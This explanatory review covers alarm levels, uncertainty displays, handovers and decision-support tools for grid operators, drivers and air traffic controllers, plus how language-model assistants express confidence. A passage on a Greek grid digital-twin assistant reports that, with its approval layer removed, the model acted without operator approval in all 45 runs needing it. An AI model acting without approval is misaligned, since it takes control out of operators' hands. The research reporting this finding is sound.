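In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) compared a graded "likelihood" alarm with a binary one, which is only on or off. Participants responded to alarms while doing a second task, and only some could check the alarms against the underlying data. People with the likelihood alarm trusted it more, followed it more often and did better on both tasks. Being able to check improved responses to both kinds of alarm, but checking hurt performance on the second task only with the binary alarm, presumably because it didn't show people which alarms most needed a check.

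Wickens and Colcombe found no such benefit. Their three-level alert added an amber border, or the spoken words "traffic traffic", for aircraft that would pass at about the 3-mile limit. It didn't make pilots more accurate overall, and in the first experiment it increased tracking error by about 7%, mainly when the alert was visual. When tracking was difficult, it also slowed responses in the first experiment and reduced accuracy in the second.

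The published counts suggest why. This table gives the share of aircraft at each alert level that were on a conflicting course:

| | Binary alert, first experiment | Three levels, first experiment | Binary alert, second experiment | Three levels, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full alert | 78% | 81% | 72% | 71% |
| Middle level | – | 48% | – | 50% |
| No alert | 29% | 28% | 18% | 14% |

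The full alert was hardly more trustworthy with three levels than with two. The middle level was correct about half the time in a task where about half of the aircraft were conflicts, so it gave the pilots another signal to interpret but almost no information. The result is a good reason not to add an uninformative level, but it is only weak evidence against likelihood alarms in general.

Extra alarm levels are most likely to help when they differ enough in reliability to justify different responses, and when the operator has other work and a quick way to check. Workload alone doesn't determine whether they help. In an earlier experiment by Sorkin and colleagues, cited by Wickens and Colcombe, a likelihood alarm helped people respond to alarms when their other task was hard, but Wickens and Colcombe's own pilots did worse with one under those conditions.

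An alarm's level can also show the operator how easily the alarm could be wrong. *Probabilistic forecasting of overload alarm significance and robustness in power distribution grids* (Mirshekali, Shadi and Shaker, 2026) forecasts transformer overloads and calculates how significant each one is and how robust the alarm is to uncertainty. The operator should look more closely at the forecast if a 1% overestimate of the load would be enough to cause a false warning, but should act to prevent the overload if the warning would hold despite a 10% error.

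### A competition with an attention budget

The 2021 competition "Learning to run a power network with trust", which attracted 100 participants, also tested how well software agents chose when to call for an operator's attention. The organisers, Marot and colleagues, wanted to discourage both silence and constant alarms.

Each agent ran a simulated grid through 24 separate weeks in five-minute steps. About once a day, an opponent program disconnected a power line for between two and eight hours. If the agent could no longer supply all the demand, the week ended in a blackout. An agent with low confidence in its actions could send an alarm that named one of three areas of the grid.

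Software stood in for the operator. It consisted of an "attention budget" that limited how often an agent could send alarms:

- each alarm used 1 unit
- the budget recovered by 1.5 units a day while the agent sent no alarms
- the budget could never exceed 3 units

An agent with a full budget could send three alarms in a row, but then had to wait about 16 hours to send another. Nobody read the alarms or took over, and sending one didn't change what happened on the grid.

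An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout. Later than that, the organisers reasoned, an operator would have no time to study the problem, while an earlier alarm would not be specific enough. They set the ideal lead time at 35 minutes. For an alarm sent t minutes before a blackout, the paper gives the score as

100 × (1 − |35 − t| / 25) × A

where A is 1 if the alarm named the right area and 0.67 if it did not. An agent that avoided a blackout scored 100 for the week, and one that had a blackout without a timely alarm scored −200. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of operating the grid made up the other 70%.

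The two best agents had these results:

| | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | 57.45 | 47.63 |
| Operating-cost score | 59.80 | 54.69 |
| Alarm score | 51.94 | 31.17 |
| Weeks without a blackout | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Blackouts with a timely alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with less than 1 unit of budget | 1.5% | 10% |

Both agents survived the same number of weeks, so the winner's advantage came from cheaper operation and better-timed alarms. Even so, it gave no timely warning of three of its eight blackouts. Most of its alarms were also false in the sense used above. It sent 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the 132 days that it kept the grid running, and only five blackouts followed a timely one. Some of the others may have marked real dangers that the agent then overcame, but an operator who answered every alarm would have dealt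 with about 15 of these for each timely warning of a blackout.

The alarms were even worse at naming the right area. Only one of the nine timely alarms from the two agents did so, based on the scores for individual weeks, which fit a version of the formula in which |35 − t| / 25 is squared. Guessing among three areas would be right about three times in nine. In a real control room, an alarm that named the wrong area would send the operator to the wrong part of the grid with about half an hour left.

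Once an agent had used up its alarm budget, it had to stay silent whatever happened. Marot and colleagues describe blackouts in which both agents' last alarms were well timed partly because the agents then had no budget left to send another. A real operator might take the silence after such an alarm to mean that the danger had passed. A control room that limits alarms should therefore let the most serious ones through regardless, or at least show when the tool has reached its limit.

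Neither agent relied mainly on a calibrated estimate of its own reliability. The winner searched up to four steps ahead and sent an alarm if it found no sequence of actions that would relieve an overload. The runner-up combined rules about overloads and disconnected lines with a learned model that estimated how appropriate an alarm would be and could trigger one when that estimate exceeded 70%.

### Warning before the line fails

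In six of the seven blackouts without a timely alarm, the last alarm came only 10 minutes before the blackout. Marot and colleagues explain that these late alarms often followed the sudden loss of a high-voltage line. An agent that raises an alarm only after the line fails has lost most of its lead time.

The organisers therefore tested alarm rules that looked ahead. The first rule sent an alarm when one line was disconnected and another was overloaded. With this rule, an agent that took no action on the grid gave successful warnings in 14 of 24 scenarios, and a more capable agent did so in 10. The second rule also simulated the loss of each vulnerable line before it happened, which raised the results to 21 and 13 respectively. The capable agent could often solve the problems that the rule detected, so some of its alarms were unnecessary and used up its alarm budget. Its failures also had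 more complicated causes.

This kind of advance warning was the main alert task in the 2023 competition. Agents had to raise an alert when they might be unable to handle the loss of a line within the next hour. *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper from the winning company, Artelys, reports an alert score of 61.13 for its agent, compared with 48.97 and 46.55 for the next two. The alerts decided the result, since the runner-up scored slightly better on grid operation and much better on renewable energy.

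RTE also published a reward for training agents to send such alerts. According to RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward*, an agent receives these points after a simulated attack disconnects a line:

| | Agent had sent an alert | Agent had not sent an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Grid survives the next hour | −1 | +1 |
| Blackout within the hour | +2 | −10 |

These points imply a threshold for sending alerts. If q is the probability of a blackout after the line fails, sending an alert scores an average of 2q − (1 − q) points, or 3q − 1. Staying silent scores (1 − q) − 10q, or 1 − 11q. Alerting is better when q is above 1/7, or about 14%. A company that considered an unannounced blackout far worse than ten needless alerts would set a larger penalty for it, which would lower the threshold.

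The reward has no attention budget. It penalises needless alerts only when a line fails, so an agent loses nothing by sending alerts on days without a failure. An operator would still have to read those alerts. A developer using this reward would need to add a penalty for every alert, or the agent could learn to send far too many.

### Predicting when an agent will fail

A separate model can also learn to recognise situations in which an agent usually fails. In *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) collected about 40,000 simulated grid failures from three agents, one of which took no action. They trained models to predict whether the grid would survive or fail in 5, 15 or 25 minutes. The best model distinguished survival from failure 87% of the time.

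Half of the cases in that dataset were failures, so the 87% figure makes the model look better than it would be in daily use. If the model is equally accurate on both kinds of case and only 1% of situations lead to failure, about 6% of its alerts would be correct. It would give about 37 false alerts a day if it checked the grid every five minutes. The real number could be lower, because the researchers chose heavily loaded moments for the cases where the grid survived, and the model might do better in calm periods. Its longest warning, 25 minutes, is also shorter than the 35 minutes that Marot and colleagues considered ideal.

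Lehna and colleagues also sorted the failures into five types. The largest group, which made up 39% of the failures, had the most changes to the grid's layout, with an average of 5.5 substations switched from their original configuration. This is bad for a handover because the operator takes control of a grid that is close to failure and connected in a way the operator did not choose.

AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, is developing this work further. Its CORDIS summary, *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, reports that graph neural networks, which suit data about connected objects, improved failure prediction. It also reports research on conformal prediction. *AINETUS*, a February 2026 slide presentation by the project's coordinator, Bessa, groups failure prediction, uncertainty estimates and a dashboard of explanations as "alarm functions"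 of a grid assistant. The project planned to bring the software's components together at RTE in April 2026. According to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, the assistant is also meant to alert the operator when limited data prevent it from working fully autonomously. This second trigger is useful because a model with missing data may still report high confidence.

The LF Energy foundation hosts the assistant's open-source software. Its project page, *AINETUS*, places the assistant at the early "sandbox" stage and lists smart alarm management as a future use. The competition results and failure predictions don't show whether an operator would notice such an alert, believe it and find a better remedy in time.

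### Takeovers in automated driving

*Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving* (Helldin, Falkman and colleagues, 2013) reports a driving-simulator study of 59 Swedish drivers in a car that drove itself through snow. One group saw a continuous display of how uncertain the car was about its ability to keep driving, and the other did not.

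Drivers with the display took control faster on average when they had to, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less. The display seems to have let them do other things while still preparing them to take over. This is safe only if the car's confidence falls before the driver has to take over, because a driver who is looking elsewhere may not see a hazard that the car has also failed to detect.

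*Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013) also found a benefit in a simulator. Drivers who saw a symbol when the automation was uncertain kept a larger safety margin, measured as time to collision, when the automation failed. These drivers gave the automation higher trust ratings, while Helldin and colleagues' drivers gave lower ones, so trust ratings alone cannot show whether a display works.

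In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze and colleagues (2019) showed drivers the automation's uncertainty as a stylised heartbeat with a number while they did a visual search task. Drivers changed where they looked according to the level of uncertainty and took over more safely in critical situations. But the display increased their workload and interfered with the search task. A control-room operator who must keep checking a changing display would probably have the same problems, which is one reason to use an alert instead, or a sound that operators can hear while watching other screens. In Wickens and Colcombe's first experiment, pilots detected conflicts better with spoken alerts than with coloured ones, and their tracking did not get worse.

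### Handovers in a control room

The driving experiments are evidence that an early signal of low confidence can prepare people to take over, but their reaction times don't transfer to control rooms. A driver has seconds to look up and steer, and usually knows at once what the task is. A grid operator may have half an hour and spend most of it working out what is wrong and which remedies are still possible. Noticing the alert two seconds sooner would make little difference to the operator, but understanding the situation ten minutes sooner could mean that a slow remedy is still available.

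Designers should time a control-room takeover from the alert until the operator chooses a workable remedy. An acknowledgement button records only that someone has seen the message. An operator could press it within five seconds and still not understand the problem 20 minutes later.

The tool can shorten that work by handing over its recent history along with the problem. The operator needs to know which substations the tool has switched, which plans it has tried and why it rejected them, and which actions are still under way. Some agents, including Artelys' winning agent, regularly return the grid to its original layout when conditions allow, so an operator who takes over later is more likely to find a familiar grid.

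A handover between a tool and a team also has to make clear who is in charge. If an alert appears on four screens, each person may assume a colleague is dealing with it, but if it appears on only one, the others may go on planning as though the tool were still in control. The system could send the alert to a named person, show everyone when that person has accepted control, and pass the alert to the shift leader if nobody accepts within a few minutes. The lead time has to include this wait. In the earlier example, a five-minute wait moves the latest useful alert from 35 to 40 minutes before the overload.

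Companies can rehearse rare handovers in a training simulator, including cases where the tool gives wrong advice without raising an alert. Otherwise, trainees practise responding to alerts but not spotting problems themselves.

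## Showing reasons, options and known weaknesses

An operator who learns that a plan has a 60% chance of working still has to find out what might be wrong with it. Some tools help by offering several plans to compare, giving reasons for a recommendation or describing the conditions in which they tend to fail. A control room can also change its procedure, for example by asking operators to record their own judgement before they see the advice.

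### Choosing among plans in GridOptions

TenneT first built GridOptions for a part of the Dutch 110 kV grid where many solar parks want to connect. In *C2*, Viebahn, Kop and colleagues (2024) describe how it gives operators a set of plans for the coming day and lets them choose. Each plan sets the configuration of nine substations hour by hour. Inside a substation, the lines connect to thick conductors called busbars. Opening the coupler, the switch between two busbars, splits the substation in two and shifts current onto other routes.

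The tool builds its list in five steps:

1. It calculates the load on every line for each permitted configuration and hour, both with the grid intact and after the loss of any single element. A simplified power-flow model makes this fast enough.
2. For each hour, it keeps configurations that stay within the limits, favouring those that remain usable for many hours in a row.
3. It joins these configurations into plans for the whole day. Five goals compete: low loading with the grid intact, low loading after a loss, few switching times, few open couplers and few changes at each switching time. The tool draws many random sets of weights for these goals and finds the best plans for each set.
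4. It groups the plans by the substations they change and picks the best from each group on each goal and on average. This leaves about 20 to 30 plans.
5. It recalculates those plans with the more exact simulator that operators already use.

The operator sees a table with the highest line loading in each hour, the number of substations to switch and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark values above warning thresholds. On one example day, the default plan, which keeps every coupler closed, led to many hours of overload. A plan that switched two substations in the morning removed the overload in all but one time step.

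This approach is a form of evaluative AI, in which a tool gives evidence for and against several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. In GridOptions, the figures in the table are the evidence. Low loading counts for a plan, while remaining overloads and extra switching count against it. The operator can also use information the tool lacks, such as a repair crew's plans for the afternoon.

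Comparing plans reveals weaknesses that a single recommendation could hide, but it doesn't reveal an error that affects every plan. All the figures for a day depend on the same forecast. In this invented example, the busiest line has a limit of 500 MW:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of any extra wind power that flows over the busiest line | 75% | 25% |
| Peak loading if the forecast is right | 92% | 95% |
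| Peak loading if the wind farm produces 60 MW more | 101% | 98% |

Plan A looks better in a table based on one forecast, but an ordinary forecast error would overload the line. The example shows why GridOptions, although it offers several options, still needs the uncertainty estimates that Leyli-abadi, Viebahn and colleagues listed as missing.

Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, propose a way for operators to plan a day ahead when forecasts disagree. The operator would ask the tool for plans based on each of two forecasts, then have it test each set of plans against the other forecast to expose each plan's weaknesses. The proposal came from observing operators at work, and the researchers have not tested whether it improves decisions.

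A list of options can also leave out the best one. The tool finds every good plan only if it draws enough random weights. The first version in the control room also used a fixed shortlist, because calculating new plans every day took too long and operators would have had to understand unfamiliar plans each time. TenneT intended to update the list about once a month after discussing new plans with operators, but a fixed list may not contain the best plan for an unusual day. Groeneveld and colleagues' exact algorithm partly solves this problem by returning every Pareto-optimal plan, meaning one that cannot improve on one goal without doing worse on another. The set is complete only for the configurations and simplified grid model that the algorithm uses.

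### An evaluation by all eight users

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who used it. Each operator answered questions about trust and worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Four completed every task without help, two asked a question near the end, and two needed help more often but still finished.

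Three of the operators returned for a second session. The researchers chose two for doing especially well and one for doing less well. They recorded how these operators used the tool, then asked them to rate its usability and the workload.

| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |

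Viebahn and colleagues write that offering evidence for and against several options reduces over-reliance and under-reliance. Their evaluation did not test this claim because, as they acknowledge, it included no case in which the AI gave a less than ideal solution. A workload of zero could mean that the display made good plans easy to recognise, or that the operators hardly checked them. The argument for the design is plausible, but it is not evidence that operators using GridOptions reject more bad plans.

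*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) reports an online experiment that did include wrong advice. The 104 participants, about half of them university students, answered ten customer emails by choosing among eight prepared replies, which an AI had ranked. One group saw a traffic light beside each reply and the other saw a score. For two of the emails, the AI ranked the correct reply second.

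In one of these cases, the top two replies scored 0.57 and 0.43, and both had a yellow light. About 88% of people who saw the lights chose correctly, compared with 66% of those who saw the scores. People may have compared the replies themselves because the lights were the same. In the other case, the wrong reply had a yellow light and the correct one a red light, and the group with lights did worse (84% compared with 96%). Each result depends on a single email, but both suggest that ranking and labels can lead people to choose the wrong option even when the right one is listed.

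### Advice in a controller's own style

A tool can also try to make its advice easier to accept by solving problems the way its user would. The European project MAHALO tested this idea alongside explanations of the advice. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, report simulator trials with 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden, with usable data from 32. (In a paper on the project's guidelines, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, give the total as 35 in one place and 36 in another.)

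Each controller first solved 36 conflicts between two aircraft by hand. Four to six weeks later, the controllers supervised an AI agent through 18 short runs. In each run, the agent detected a conflict and advised turning one of the aircraft. The researchers varied two features of the advice:

- **Style:** it followed the controller's own earlier solutions, the group's typical solutions or an optimised solution that ignored preferences.
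- **Reasoning:** the display gave only the new heading, added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or added both the diagram and a written explanation that included the intended distance between the aircraft.

Controllers did not consistently prefer advice in their own style. They agreed more with the optimised advice in one Italian scenario, and more with advice in their own style in one Swedish scenario. The researchers built each personal model from only six solutions per conflict, and most controllers did not solve the same conflict the same way each time. The optimised advice also differed between the countries, with a target separation between aircraft of about 7 nautical miles in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden.

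Showing more of the reasoning had no significant overall effect, though responses tended to be less positive. Controllers' intended distances help explain this. In one Italian scenario with the full explanation, controllers whose usual distance was close to the optimised distance typically left the latter unchanged, while the others typically changed it by 2.57 nautical miles. The explanation seems to have helped the others notice that the advice did not match their preference. Westin and colleagues therefore argue that transparency should help users decide whether advice suits the situation, even if they then accept less of it.

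### Why acceptance is a poor measure

Acceptance is a common outcome in studies of advice, but it combines good and bad decisions. If p is the share of advice that is right, then

acceptance rate = pH + (1 − p)F

Suppose two operators each receive 90 right recommendations and 10 wrong ones. The first accepts 81 right and 5 wrong, and the second accepts 85 right and 1 wrong. Both accept 86% of the recommendations, but the first accepts five times as many wrong ones. Sensitivity (d′) is 1.28 for the first operator and about 2.9 for the second.

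The MAHALO trials can't distinguish these two kinds of operator, because Westin and colleagues don't describe any deliberately wrong advice. If all the advice was safe, acceptance measured only the hit rate (H). The controllers in Italy could change the advice but had no button to reject it. The trials are good evidence about which advice controllers like, but they don't show which design would help controllers catch a mistake.

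Cocchioni and colleagues found the greatest benefit when advice matched the controller's style and came with little explanation, a combination that could be risky if the advice were wrong. They conclude that transparency is not required as long as the system is doing the right thing, but a controller needs some way to find out whether it is.

A tool that copies its user's habits can also copy the user's mistakes. Suppose a controller and a tool each misjudge 10% of conflicts, independently, and disagree whenever only one of them is wrong. They will disagree in 18% of conflicts and both be wrong in 1%, so disagreement will reveal 18 of every 19 conflicts in which at least one of them is wrong. If the tool imitates the controller perfectly, they never disagree, so disagreement reveals none of the controller's mistakes. Cocchioni and colleagues recognise part of this risk and advise designers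 to optimise the solution first, then adjust it to individual preferences where appropriate and check the result against performance targets.

In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight licensed air traffic controllers about an imagined AI that advises on conflicts. The controllers felt less need for an explanation when the advice matched their own assessment. All eight wanted explanations for writing reports, and seven wanted them for explaining a decision to a supervisor. Skipping the explanation saves time when the controller and the AI are both right, but an explanation read only for the report comes too late to prevent an error. Gegoff and colleagues' students may have done something similar when they knew that the automation was reliable.

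### Controllers who know where their tools fail

Air traffic controllers already work with tools they don't fully trust. For *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) observed controllers in two UK operations rooms and trainees in simulators. They also held discussions with 12 controllers and with instructors at a training college.

One controller described a tool that warned of possible conflicts whenever an aircraft was due to climb. At least half of its warnings were false, so controllers had to learn to recognise the real ones. Another said that "90% of what [the tool] does is spot on" but that some situations called for caution because the tool had misled the controller before.

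Procter and Rouncefield call this knowledge "trust contours", a mental map of where a tool is dependable and where it isn't. Controllers build the map from experience and share it with colleagues on their shift, or watch. Different watches use the same tools somewhat differently. The researchers conclude that a tool can be useful without being perfect, provided controllers recognise its weak areas and know what to do there.

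Knowing a tool's specific weakness can be more useful than knowing its average accuracy. An air traffic controller who knows that most of a tool's errors involve climbing aircraft can check those warnings more closely, while one who knows only that the tool is right 90% of the time has to be equally cautious about every warning. Knowing the weakness helps the controller tell correct warnings from incorrect ones without any change to the tool.

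The study did not measure how often controllers accepted wrong advice, so it cannot show how accurate their mental maps were. The controllers may have missed weaknesses that rarely caused visible trouble. The tools had been in use long enough for people to learn how they behaved. An update to an AI model could suddenly remove an old weakness and introduce a new one, and experienced staff might then be cautious about the wrong things.

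A company could make this knowledge more reliable by recording each error with the conditions in which it happened. For a grid tool, a useful note might read, "Solar forecasts for the hour after fog cleared were too low in 11 of 14 cases. Compare with current readings." The operator learns when to be careful, how strong the evidence is and which check would help. Engineers would have to retest each note after an update to the tool.

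### Telling people where an AI is weak

New users have no such experience, so a tool would have to tell them about its weak areas. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 272 people online. Participants read details such as a person's age, job and education, then judged whether the person earned more than $80,000. Most of them received advice from an AI model that was right 80% of the time.

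The researchers trained a second model to predict where the first one would make mistakes. It sorted people into groups with similar characteristics, so the display could give the AI's accuracy for "similar individuals". Other participants saw a confidence figure, the AI's overall accuracy, its answer alone or no AI advice at all. These were the average scores on 40 questions:

| What participants saw | Correct answers |
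|---|---|
| No AI advice | 78.0% |
| AI answer only | 79.0% |
| AI answer and its overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| AI answer and its confidence | 82.5% |
| AI answer, its overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

The last two groups did significantly better than people without AI advice. But the gain was small, since anyone who always agreed with the AI would have scored 80%.

The AI was wrong on eight of the 40 questions. The researchers chose the questions so that the displayed figure was below 80% for half of these errors and misleadingly high for the other half. The next table compares the odds of accepting advice with those in the group that saw only the AI's answer. A value of 2 means twice the odds.

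| Type of advice | With confidence | With accuracy for similar people |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 2.06 | 2.23 |
| Wrong, with a low figure | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Wrong, with a high figure | 2.79 | 1.88 |
| All wrong advice | 0.93 | 0.82 |

Both displays made people more likely to reject wrong advice marked with a low figure, but also more likely to accept wrong advice marked with a high one. Across all wrong advice, neither display made a statistically significant difference. The displays mainly led people to accept correct advice more often, as the display of reasoning did in Tatasciore and colleagues' vehicle experiment.

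Behzad and colleagues say that information about strengths and weaknesses calibrated trust slightly better than confidence did, but the differences between those two groups were not significant. The experiment is also a limited test of the idea. Unlike the UK controllers, who knew which situations caused trouble, participants saw a percentage for "similar individuals" without learning what made them similar or why the AI struggled with them, so they had nothing new to check.

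Finding the weak areas automatically is also difficult. The second model distinguished the first model's right answers from its wrong ones only 66% of the time. A list of weaknesses from such a model needs the same testing as a confidence figure, because operators could relax in any area the list leaves out.

### Asking for a judgement first

Operators don't always use the information they have. Cognitive forcing makes them stop and think before they accept advice, usually in one of three ways:

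- **Judgement first:** operators record their own choice before the tool reveals its recommendation. They can then compare two separate judgements, and a disagreement prompts them to look again.
- **Delayed advice:** the tool waits before showing its recommendation. This gives operators time to think, although they may use it for another task.
- **Required check:** the tool accepts a decision only after the operator has looked at particular evidence or run a test.

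Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). According to Markus and colleagues, the approach reduced over-reliance but demanded more mental effort, and participants did not find it pleasant to use. Markus and colleagues don't give the size of these effects, so readers can't tell from their summary whether the errors avoided would justify the effort in a control room. User ratings could also mislead a company, because staff may most enjoy the version that requires the least checking.

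People who form their own judgment before seeing advice can still follow wrong advice. In an experiment by Fregosi and colleagues, participants first solved each logic puzzle alone, yet many then gave up a right answer for a wrong one marked as highly confident. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it cannot show how many more people would have been misled without that step.

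In the MAHALO guidelines, Cocchioni and colleagues instead recommend giving advice before the controller has decided what to do. Early advice saves effort and avoids a conflict between the controller's decision and the system's advice, but it also removes the independent judgement that could reveal a mistake. Whether the benefits outweigh that loss depends on how much time is available and how much harm an error would do.

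Cognitive forcing on every decision would take too long. Take the earlier example of a calibrated tool that makes 100 recommendations a day, and suppose that recording a judgement takes four minutes:

| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Expected errors | Total time | Time per expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 4 | 40 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 90% | 20 | 2 | 80 minutes | 40 minutes |
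| 98% | 70 | 1.4 | 280 minutes | 200 minutes |

Using the procedure for all 100 recommendations would take almost seven hours. Using it only for those below 95% confidence would take two hours and cover 6 of the 7.4 expected errors, though operators would not catch all 6. However, the request would reveal the tool's low confidence, and operators could learn to relax when no request appeared. Including a random sample of high-confidence recommendations, as with ordinary checks, would reduce this problem.

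Required checks can also turn into routine clicks. In the GridOptions evaluation, operators sometimes skipped the diagram of the exact switching actions because they already knew the actions. That is reasonable with a familiar shortlist, but it would be dangerous if the plans changed every day. A check is harder to complete without looking if the operator must enter something found only in the evidence, such as the name of the most heavily loaded line.

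### Seconds, minutes and hours

Koster and colleagues observed in TenneT's control room that forecasts become more certain as an event approaches, while time pressure rises. They propose different ways of working with the tool at each stage. After a sudden line failure, for example, the operator would limit the search to one region and to plans that the tool can find in under five minutes, then choose from the results. This table combines their proposals with the other evidence, but the advice on cognitive forcing is mostly a judgement:

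| Time to decide | What to show | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds, such as aircraft about to come too close | One action and its intended result, such as the distance between the aircraft | None at that moment. Operators learn the tool's weak areas in training. |
| Minutes, such as an overload after a line fails | A few plans, each with its remaining overloads and any known weakness that applies | A quick judgement first, such as naming the line at risk and a likely remedy, if it leaves time to act |
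| Hours, such as planning tomorrow's grid | A varied set of plans, tested against several forecasts | A recorded first choice and a check that uses separate data, at least for the most harmful errors |

In support of the first row, Cocchioni and colleagues report that controllers under time pressure generally want any workable solution and don't want to search through layers of explanation.

Work done in the slower stages can also help in the faster ones. An operator comparing plans in the evening can note why the second-best plan lost and what conditions would make it the better choice. If a line fails the next afternoon, the operator on duty has an already examined plan and needs only to check whether the conditions in the note apply.

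## Confidence expressed by language-model assistants

A grid operator can ask a language-model assistant which procedure applies to an overheating transformer and get a fluent answer within seconds. The language model, a program trained on text, produces the answer by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The answer's wording suggests some level of confidence even without a percentage, so operators receive a confidence signal whether or not anyone designed one.

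### Assistants built for infrastructure

Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, compare their prototype with several others built by power-grid researchers. One of these, aLLarMa, helps interpret alarms, and another, GridMind, passes questions about power flow and equipment failures to conventional solvers. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes a model that proposes grid actions in a fixed format so that existing analysis tools can check them before anyone carries them out.

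Mylonas and colleagues' assistant works on a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid, a simulation fed with measurements from the real grid. The language model only chooses an analysis tool from an approved list, fills in its settings and explains the result. A separate software layer inserts the numbers and blocks any action with side effects until an operator approves it. In 590 benchmark runs, the main model chose the right tool 96.5% of the time and completed 93.7% of the tasks. When the researchers removed the layer, the same model acted without approval in all 45 runs that required it. No operators took part in these tests.

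Other projects are further from giving operators advice. Larson (2026), in *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*, reports work with the US Department of Energy on automating reactor control and reducing licensing paperwork. The department is also developing an AI system to help developers correct their grid-connection applications, according to POWER Magazine's *The Genesis Mission*. R&D World's *As U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS* reports that the models in Brookhaven National Laboratory's GridSearch learn from voltages, power and frequency instead of text, so GridSearch is not a language model.

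None of these projects covers railways or air traffic, and none records how operators use an assistant during a shift. A second article by Larson, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026), describes federal funding for tools to support grid operators in real time, but the funding doesn't show that the tools work.

### Four sources of a confidence figure

**Token probabilities** are the probabilities the model calculates for each possible next word. When the assistant is about to name a line, for example, it might give "North" a 70% probability and "South" 20%. These figures reflect uncertainty about the wording as well as the facts. The model may divide the probability between "open the coupler" and "split the substation" even if both describe the same action. Many commercial suppliers also withhold these figures.

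When a developer asks a model how confident it is, it may answer with a percentage. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that this figure is generated text, like the rest of the model's output. The model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right.

**Agreement among repeated answers** measures consistency. A developer can ask the same question ten times, group the answers by meaning and report 80% confidence if eight agree. But if the assistant is reading an outdated procedure, all ten answers may agree and be wrong. Ten answers also take about ten times as much computing as one.

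**A separate checking model** reads the answer and estimates whether it is right. It helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first model, but a developer can't assume it will, even if another company built it. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models from six companies the same 41 questions about synthetic financial documents. Of the questions that at least one model got wrong, 47% were missed by at least four models. Revised scoring reduced that share to 14%, but the models still tended to get the same questions wrong.

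### How well recent models are calibrated

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, compared two measures of a model's confidence in the same decisions. GPT-4.1 had to pick the puzzle piece a person had described. The researchers recorded the token probability of each choice, then separately asked the model to divide its confidence among the available pieces. The model chose correctly in 53% of 554 cases.

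| Confidence figure | Average confidence | Expected calibration error | Discrimination (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 97% | 44 points | 0.64 |
| Token probability after temperature scaling | 53% | 16 points | 0.62 |
| Stated confidence | 55% | 15 points | 0.65 |

Temperature scaling corrected most of the overconfidence but did not make the figure more useful for finding errors. The stated confidence did about as well without recalibration. Neither measure was good for telling right choices from wrong ones.

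In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions three times each. They measured stated confidence with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. An answer stated at 90% scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

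Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, at 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367.

The score, which the researchers treat as a measure of calibration, also depends on accuracy. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.25 and would rank below the guessing baseline. However, no perfectly calibrated model can have an expected score above 0.25, so a score of 0.367 is clear evidence of miscalibration.

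Sánchez's test includes newer models. When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence for every answer, averaging 98.5%, but was right 82.9% of the time. An operator reviewing only answers below 90% confidence would therefore have missed all its errors. Fable 5 stated at least 90% confidence for 97 of its 123 answers, with an average confidence of 94.5% and an accuracy of 94.8%. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents, its accuracy at that confidence level fell to 88.9%, while its average confidence fell only to 93.5%.

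These gaps may be overstated, because an audit found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong. The questions were also about finance, so a grid company can't use the percentages to predict how often an assistant will misread a switching procedure. The difference between the two models is a good reason to retest calibration whenever a supplier changes the model.

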